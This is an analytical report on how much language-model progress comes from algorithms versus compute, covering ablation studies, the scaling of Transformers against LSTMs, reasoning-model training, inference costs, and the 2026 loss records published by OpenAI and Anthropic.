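The statistical estimates also share a problem described in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025). Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year, but some are ahead of others, and a laboratory's algorithms can affect how much data and compute it chooses to use.

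If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons. The formula includes the amount of data but not the quality of each laboratory's methods, so it attributes the whole advantage to data. It then overestimates how useful data is and underestimates how fast algorithms are improving. These errors are reversed if laboratories with excellent methods need only modest amounts of data to beat their competitors, while weaker ones try to compensate with more data.

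Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement in data efficiency of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the real error is upwards. DeepMind's experiments, which kept the algorithms fixed, put the scaling law's data exponent β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so it could be about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, 3× a year would shrink to

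e^(ln 3 / 9) ≈ 1.13

or 13% a year. Whitfill presents the factor of nine only as a first pass, since the two studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the size of the models in their dataset. Experiments avoid the problem because researchers, rather than competing laboratories, decide which model gets which algorithm and how much compute.

### Testing improvements one at a time

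Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on improvements made up to 2023. They started with a small language model of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main calculation | After it | 1.87× |
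| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

Normalization keeps the numbers inside a model at a steady size. Position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens. Activations are the simple operations between matrix multiplications, and the learning-rate schedule sets the size of the adjustments at each stage of training.

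Multiplying the gains measured separately for each algorithmic change overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from the separate tests. From the older LSTM design to the modern model, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the actual gain was 7.9×. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates how much the new engine contributed.

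The paper multiplies this 7.9× by estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts models (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×), for a total of about 76×. The 22,000× from the historical data is still about 290 times larger.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

The missing factor may come from improvements that save more computation in larger training runs. The most important of these is the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which replaced designs such as long short-term memory (LSTM) networks.

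An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each token, it calculates "gates", values between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each number to keep and how much new information to add. If a number in memory is 4 and the network keeps half of it and adds 3, the updated number is 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5. Everything the network retains about the earlier text has to fit into this fixed-length list.

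A Transformer instead keeps a separate list for every token. Its attention mechanism compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and uses those weights to average their information. The model can therefore directly use a name from a thousand tokens earlier, without carrying it through a thousand updates. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

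Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. After subtracting an assumed floor of 1.9 from the loss, they found

Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

The Transformer's larger exponent means its loss falls faster as compute (C) grows. Setting the two formulas equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with C. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows in proportion to C^0.39, so ten times as much compute makes it about 2.4 times larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it.

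The other changes in the experiments had little effect on the exponent. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern model's 0.093, and the choice of optimizer also made little difference.

The gain from the Chinchilla correction, which was to train smaller models on more data, also grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula that puts the gain over the earlier advice at about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18× at 10^24. It grows because developers following the earlier advice would put an ever larger share of the compute into parameters. But the formula uses the constants that DeepMind originally published, which did not fit DeepMind's own data well. With the corrected constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about 2.4× instead of 3.7×.

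The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the total. Better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements could explain the remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000×. But at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from algorithms is only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have delivered in ten years. Most of the benefit went to developers who could afford large training runs.

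### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 figure is 130,000 times higher. According to the extrapolation, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a 2023 model, but nobody has trained one that large to check.

Small errors in the exponents therefore have large effects on the estimated total. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger but held the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they instead held the constant in front of the formula fixed, it ranged from 17× to over 2 million×, though this also changes the losses they had measured. The two scale-dependent changes remained the main source of the gain in both tests, so that finding is more robust than the total of 3,360×.

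A better-tuned LSTM might also close some of the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Similarly, plain gradient descent was considered a poor way to train Transformers until another team found settings that almost eliminated its disadvantage.

Earlier evidence is mixed. One study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but studies of translation and other tasks found that changing the design hardly affects the exponent. Two estimates of the Transformer's gain at 2017 scale roughly agree. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give 77×, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives 20× to 50×, calculated from the translation results in the original Transformer paper. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate is much lower even for larger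 training runs, at 6.6× for 10^22 FLOP (95% confidence interval 3.2× to 28×) and 7.2× for 10^25 FLOP (3.3× to 46×).

The experiments didn't vary the training data, and they cover nothing after 2023, so they leave out reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its review even though training compute hardly grew. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that improvement, and Epoch AI thinks better data probably can.

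### Improvements that help at any scale

Sanderson and colleagues also separate compute-dependent advances, which depend on scale, from compute-independent ones. They count the Transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent, and rotary position encoding and layer normalization as compute-independent.

They tested this with small models of two sizes. The compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. This fits the theory, but results from two small sizes can't show that the benefit keeps growing in larger models.

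The two teams disagree most about mixture of experts. In this design, a layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only one or a few of them. The model can have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. The Switch Transformer, for example, had 7 billion parameters but needed no more computation per token than an ordinary model with 200 million, and it performed much better. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from mixture of experts at about 7×, based on the training speed that the Switch Transformer's developers reported. Gundlach and colleagues consider 2× the most that existing comparisons support. They treat the gain as constant across scales, though they note that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may depend on scale. If the gain does grow with compute, their table understates what developers have achieved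 since 2017.

Careful engineering can greatly reduce the computing needed to train a model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and was no more capable. Several factors explain the 11-fold difference, including the design, the number format and the data, though some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures.

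### Choosing what to compare with

If some algorithmic gains grow with compute, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a thought experiment in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. By 2025, the Transformer's advantage has grown tenfold because the training runs are larger. Anyone comparing the models with LSTMs would measure algorithmic progress of almost 40% a year, even though the algorithms had not changed since 2018.

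Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their own results. In a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at 2×. Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows whether the methods in use are still improving.

This matters for what would happen if compute stopped growing. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, so better algorithms always help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

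capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100 and A at 1,000, capability is 100 × 100 = 10,000. Doubling A changes nothing, while doubling T raises capability to 40,000. If capability worked this way, algorithm research would eventually achieve nothing without more chips. The paper says Gundlach and colleagues have shown conclusively that the usual assumption is wrong. That claim is too strong for results from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, but it is plausible that the assumption is wrong in the direction those results suggest.

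How much this inflates AI companies' internal figures depends on how the companies calculate them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they compare each new model with the scaling curve of the previous year's algorithms. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the company reports a 3.3× gain. To remove the effect of scale, it would use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute would be 2.5×.

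The correction is small because compute grows only a few times over between two models. The previous year's algorithms also already include the Transformer, so its growing advantage over LSTMs cancels out. Davidson therefore thinks scale dependence doesn't much weaken the case that automated research could speed up AI progress without more hardware. The argument is sound if companies measure progress this way, but they have not published the data. Scale dependence also remains a problem for estimates such as Ho and colleagues' from 2024, which cover more than a decade and begin before the Transformer.

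### Methods that make large runs possible

All these rates measure savings in FLOP, which leaves out some of the most valuable work on algorithms, such as the Transformer's parallel training. An LSTM has to finish one token before it can start the next, so even 100,000 chips can't share the work on a single passage efficiently. During training, a Transformer processes all the tokens of a passage together, which suits chips built for large matrix multiplications. Even if an LSTM could match a modern model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the training run might take too long to be practical.

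FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations. Ordinary attention calculates a score for every pair of tokens and writes the scores to the chip's main memory. For a passage of 100,000 tokens, that is 10^10 scores, or 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a model repeats this many times in every layer. FlashAttention calculates the scores in small blocks, keeps each block in the fast memory next to the multipliers, and adds its contribution to a running result, so it never has to store all the scores at once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that this made some training runs three times faster but gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1, meaning no reduction in the number of operations.

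Other methods make long texts practical to process by changing the calculation. With sparse attention, the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. In one version, the number of earlier tokens compared grows with the square root of the text's length, so a passage of 100,000 tokens needs about 30 million comparisons instead of 10 billion. Multi-query attention reduces the data the model stores for each earlier token. At first this made models slightly worse, but later versions recovered most of the loss. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much compute these methods save, because some long-text tasks would be impractical without them.

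Normalization's gain of 1.87× understates its importance in large models. If each of 100 layers made the numbers passing through it 10% larger, they would end up almost 14,000 times too large, and training would fail. Normalization prevents this by rescaling the numbers at every layer. An unstable run wastes a few hours in a small experiment, but at the frontier it can waste months of work on tens of thousands of chips. Gundlach and colleagues had this problem even at their small scale, where they found it almost impossible to train larger Transformers with plain gradient descent and large batches of text.

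Engineers also have to keep the chips busy as clusters grow. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, but in a larger cluster this falls to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. If better software brings it back to 60%, the company gets 1.5 times as much useful computation. Outsiders who assume a constant 60% when they estimate compute have already counted that gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that some of the higher rates AI companies quote include it again as algorithmic progress.

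## Reinforcement learning, longer thinking and the laboratories' loss records

Most estimates of algorithmic progress describe pretraining, and several of the underlying studies stop in 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers make reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, using tasks whose answers a program can check.

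### How practice on checkable tasks works

Suppose the task is a competition mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes 16 attempts, each with its own reasoning, and a program compares the final answers with the correct one. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A common method then gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = score − average score of the group

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training program makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Over many thousands of problems, habits that lead to right answers, such as splitting a problem into parts or checking a result, become more common. Nobody has to write examples of these habits for the model to copy.

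If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need tasks that the current model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. They also need a good base model, because a model that never solves a problem produces no correct attempts to reinforce. Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge.

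Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for the feedback it provides. For a model with 100 billion parameters and attempts of 20,000 tokens, writing the attempts takes 2 × N operations per token and training on them takes another 6 × N. One problem therefore takes

16 × 20,000 × 8 × 10^11 ≈ 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP

and yields 16 right-or-wrong marks. In pretraining, the same compute would cover about 430,000 tokens, each with a known right answer. The marks can still be worth the price, because they measure whether the model solved the problem, and pretraining rewards that only indirectly.

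The tasks are a new kind of data. A task environment consists of an assignment, the software that the model may use, and a checker. In programming, the environment could be a copy of a real project with a fault in it, plus automatic tests that fail until the model repairs the fault. Developers can reuse an environment many times because the model writes new attempts each time.

Reasoning models combine a new training method, a new use of compute and a new kind of data. The method achieves little without both suitable tasks and the compute for millions of attempts at them.

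The choice of practice tasks probably affects what a model becomes good at. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "targeted training for professional environments". On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, the model scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the much broader Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it gained only 0.3 points. OpenAI doesn't list the practice tasks, so other changes could also explain the uneven gains.

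### How longer answers become better answers

A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is, so it has to write more tokens to put more computation into a difficult problem. The written steps also serve as memory. To multiply 37 by 48, for example, a model can write down 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 296, and then only has to add the two numbers it has written.

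A long solution has more steps where an error can occur, so the model's ability to correct errors matters a great deal. If a solution has 50 steps and each is right 98% of the time, the whole solution is right only 36% of the time (0.98^50). If the model notices and fixes half of its errors, each step is right 99% of the time and the whole solution is right 61% of the time.

Another way to use inference compute is to make several attempts. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in n attempts is

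1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 10%, the chance of at least one correct attempt is 65% for 10 attempts, 88% for 20 and 99% for 40, so the second doubling of compute adds less than the first. The method also needs a way to recognise a correct attempt, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for an essay.

Longer thinking makes an answer more expensive. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a 200-token answer costs one cent, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost a dollar.

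### How much faster capability has risen

The ECI has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six for models without reasoning, which suggests a break in the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such a change could be part of a smooth curve by fitting eight types of curve to early data on four measures of capability and checking how well each predicted the performance of later models.

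Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions across these three measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. For any single measure, however, several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

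The fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change is hard to detect. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers easily. Progress may have sped up less in other kinds of work.

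Ho and Berg estimate that a model without reasoning training would need roughly ten times as much training compute to do equally well. Frontier training compute grows 5× a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

A comparison with pretraining loss makes the effect easier to see. The figures below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article on measuring capability. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

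| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. The two models had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, a gain that would have taken more than three and a half years at six points a year. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons include the effects of all post-training and of longer answers, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

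Some of the speed-up may be temporary. A commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in its use of compute. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% is a hundredfold increase, but it only doubles the total. Another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. Once further growth requires such large increases in total compute, both kinds of training can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. The commenter expected the episode to put progress less than a year ahead of the older trend.

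The ECI was still rising at the faster rate in November 2026, more than two years after o1. A brief catch-up would probably have ended sooner, but the later gains may have a different cause from the first ones.

### Whether progress depends on more expensive answers

If models improve only by writing ever more tokens, their benchmark scores could rise while they become too expensive to use. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that costs are rising exponentially and that the hourly cost of some models is approaching that of human workers.

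Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees, on the basis of what models cost to run on METR's tasks. A comment there suggests a simple check, which is to compare how quickly costs and time horizons double. If the cost of a task at the time horizon doubles every c months and the horizon itself every h months, the cost of replacing one hour of human work changes each year by a factor of

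2^(12/c − 12/h)

*thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* reports that the time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024. If costs doubled every six months, replacing an hour of human work would cost half as much each year. If costs doubled every three months, it would cost twice as much each year, and progress would increasingly depend on users' willingness to pay.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra also count against the worry, because longer answers cannot explain its gains over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. On ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, Astra scored 42.4% to Sol's 30.3% and wrote substantially fewer tokens.

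But the company chose which comparisons to publish, and time per task is not the same as cost. Its main tables give each model's best score at any level of effort, so they don't show whether the two models used similar amounts of compute. The METR tasks are mostly well-defined software work, and costs may have grown faster on other kinds of work.

A task that is expensive when a model first succeeds at it usually becomes cheaper to repeat. If models of a given ability become about 3× more efficient to run each year, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $11 in two years. Expensive reasoning can therefore delay the practical use of a new ability without preventing it. The evidence supports Redwood Research's view that rising inference costs explain only a minor part of recent progress, but that evidence covers few kinds of work.

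### OpenAI's loss record

Reasoning models drew attention away from pretraining, and by 2025 many people thought pretraining had stopped improving. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. He wants companies to use loss in setting shared safety limits, and thought this urgent enough to publish the figures even though they help competitors.

In a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff said the company's own code has remained their best test because models shouldn't have seen it in training, as it has never been public. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", referring to the single repository that holds the company's code.

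According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, then changed little for almost three years. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and have since dropped below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

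At a loss of 0.91, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 40% (e^−0.91). At 0.76 it gives 47%. The difference looks small for one token but accumulates over a passage. The probability of predicting 100 tokens in a row correctly rises by a factor of

e^(100 × 0.15) ≈ 3.3 million

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who analysed the loss record for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to it, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend gave a speed-up of between four and ten times.

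### What a scaling law would have predicted

Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute makes the loss fall by less each year. When parameters and data grow in balance, the law reduces to

L = E + K / C^γ

where E is the floor, K is a constant and C is the training compute. The corrected Chinchilla constants give γ = αβ/(α + β), or about 0.18. If compute grows 5× a year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by about 25% a year. A model that starts 0.40 above the floor would be at 0.30 after one year and 0.225 after two, so the yearly improvement drops from 0.10 to 0.075.

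Nobody knows the floor for loss on OpenAI's code. Pachocki acknowledges this and adds that close to the floor even a small fall in loss could mean a large gain in intelligence, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). The table shows what the same exponent implies for three possible floors, starting from a loss of 0.90.

| Assumed floor | Predicted fall in one year at 5× compute | Yearly growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.156 |
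|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.2× | 5.4× |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.4× | 16× |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 1.9× | 4,900× |

If the loss floor is low, the steep fall in 2026 looks ordinary, but progress in the earlier years looks oddly slow. OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining would have grown less than 2× a year in those years, even though the industry's largest training runs grew about 5× a year and methods also improved. If the floor is high, compute alone can't explain the 2026 fall.

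GPT-4.5's loss gives some reason to doubt the exponent of 0.18. By OpenAI's convention, each whole GPT number stands for about 100 times as much compute, so GPT-4.5 should represent ten times as much as GPT-4. With that exponent, the extra compute would remove about a third of the loss above the floor. The loss actually fell from 0.91 to 0.876, which would put the floor at 0.81, but later models have gone well below that. Either loss on this code falls more slowly with compute than the Chinchilla law predicts, or GPT-4.5's training used compute inefficiently. A smaller exponent would make it harder to explain the 2026 results by larger training runs, while inefficient training would mean OpenAI had room to catch up.

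### Anthropic's record

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 with an account of the company's losses. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of its record and OpenAI's are comparable. METR added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss, too, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, this may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

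Kaplan welcomes the sharing of such data but sees problems with using loss alone as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and developers can shift the figure by changing how they arrange training or format the test. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic plans to track several measures, including overall capability and how much AI speeds up AI research.

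### Why the capability indices show no matching break

The ECI and the METR Capability Index (MCI) show no change of trend in early 2026. If lower loss makes models more capable, a sudden fall in loss should also have appeared in these measures.

GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on AECI. If that ratio held, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add roughly 56 points a year, four times the recent growth of the ECI. One pair of models is weak evidence for such a ratio, but the indices would have to be very insensitive to loss for a sevenfold acceleration not to show up in them at all.

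Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR suggested an explanation in a short note on 5 December. They think models differ in how efficiently they use additional output tokens, as well as in how well the base model predicts text. Benchmarks let a model write long answers, so better use of tokens raises the score even when loss stays the same. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens at first and mainly in loss later. As an invented example, an index could rise by 14 points in each of two years, with 12 points from better use of tokens and two from lower loss in the first year, and four from tokens and ten from loss in the second.

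Techkoll points out that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. The explanation fits the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3, and overfeed.news reports that OpenAI also says written reasoning doesn't reduce a model's loss. One could test the explanation by running old and new models on the same benchmarks with reasoning switched off. If it is right, those scores should rise faster from early 2026.

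The indices may also be missing some of the gain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A test that the best models nearly always pass can't show further improvement.

### Competing explanations for the steep fall

Several causes could explain the steep fall in OpenAI's loss, and more than one may have contributed. Each would leave different evidence, but most of the figures needed to tell them apart are unpublished.

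| Possible cause | What it predicts | Unpublished figures that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs after a pause | New models lie on the old curve of loss against training compute | Training compute of each of the 13 models |
| Stored-up research applied at once | One large drop, then a slower decline | When OpenAI found each method, when it used it, and how much compute it saved |
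| Better data | An old training method also does better on the new data | Losses of old methods retrained on new data |
| AI-assisted research | The fall continues or steepens, and other companies have one too | Research compute, and gains from ideas that AI found or tested |
| Measurement artefact | The bend shrinks or disappears on other unseen text | Losses on several new texts, counted per character |

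Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the recent models lie on the same line as the old ones, OpenAI simply used more compute. If they lie below it, better methods or data contributed too. OpenAI already has these numbers, so this would be the easiest test to run.

The best-supported account combines the first two causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud's date is very close to the bend in METR's fit. GPT-6.2 Astra followed some months later, enough time for another large training run. gw therefore thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated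 research results, and then used its existing computing capacity for a series of larger runs.

This explanation is consistent with OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the product of "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas. It is also consistent with the contrast with Anthropic, whose loss fell more steadily, with less of a bend in the trend. If it is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its stored research and spare capacity. Data from 2027 would show whether it does.

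Better data could have the same effect on the graph. Raschka gives the example of how much code to include in the training mix. Since OpenAI measures loss on code, a larger share of code could lower that loss sharply without making the model much better at anything else. That would also help explain why the capability indices didn't bend. Losses on unseen history books, medical articles or conversations would show whether the improvement is general.

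### Whether AI is speeding up the research

The explanation with the largest consequences is that AI now helps develop its own successors. Pachocki writes in his article that models have started to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, but most of the public evidence on this concerns Anthropic.

METR investigated Anthropic with access to internal information and found that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3× to 3×. The METR team thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, but outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the team found most informative.

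Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how productive the researchers would have to be. Training compute hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, a given speed-up requires the square of that increase in labour:

2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

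Because researchers find the easier improvements first, Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold. If progress speeds up research this way, it should keep accelerating.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses the formula

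software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but AI's share falls below half when Tadepalli includes the likely growth in research compute. The calculation assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to the help from AI. Anthropic could confirm or correct this by publishing the amounts.

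Anthropic's acceleration may also have an older cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, examines ECI scores company by company. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore reflect the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year later. This would explain the ECI scores without any help from AI researchers, but reinforcement learning barely changes the loss, so it can't explain the fall in OpenAI's or Anthropic's loss in 2026.

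Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reports OpenAI's figures on its own research. OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November 2026 as in July, and lines of code per person also rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If experiments limit progress, much of the additional code may have had little effect. Alternatively, AI may help researchers choose better experiments, which a count of experiments wouldn't show.

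AI assistance is also a poor explanation for the years before the bend. It could have made the loss fall faster in 2026, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's loss was nearly flat from 2023 to 2025, whereas a pause in scaling does.

### Whether the bend is real

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of unseen text. A small sample makes each loss less certain, but all the models predict the same text, so much of the error affects them equally and largely cancels out in comparisons between them.

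A change in how models split text into tokens could also distort the graph. OpenAI introduced a new method with GPT-4o. If it produces 5% fewer tokens from the same code, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.904 × 0.95, or 0.859, per old token. Without a correction, the graph would hide a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could make the early years look too flat, but it wouldn't create a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

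Leakage could also distort the comparison. If recent models trained on code that resembles the test code, perhaps because similar AI systems wrote both, they would predict it better without being better at other things. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the effect of different tokenizers. Testing all 13 models on text that people wrote after the newest model finished training would reduce leakage.

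To separate the effect of compute from everything else, OpenAI would also have to train a small model with its 2026 methods and data, using the same amount of compute as an earlier model. Davidson recommends this comparison for measuring algorithmic progress. OpenAI could then measure how much of the remaining gain came from the data by training a second small model with the old methods and the new data.

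## How studies divide the credit, and why the shares differ

Even with the results of all those test runs, OpenAI would have to decide how to divide the credit for gains that need two changes at once. In an invented example, a model's score depends on its compute and its algorithm like this:

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 10 | 15 |
| New compute | 30 | 60 |

Together, the two changes raise the score by 50 points. If the developer adds the compute first, it raises the score by 20 points and the algorithm then adds 30. If the developer adds the algorithm first, the algorithm raises the score by 5 points and the compute then adds 45. Compute's share of the gain is 40% in one order and 90% in the other, and the four scores provide no basis for choosing between the two orders.

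The new compute alone adds 20 points, and the new algorithm alone adds 5. The remaining 25 points, half of the gain, come only from combining the two.

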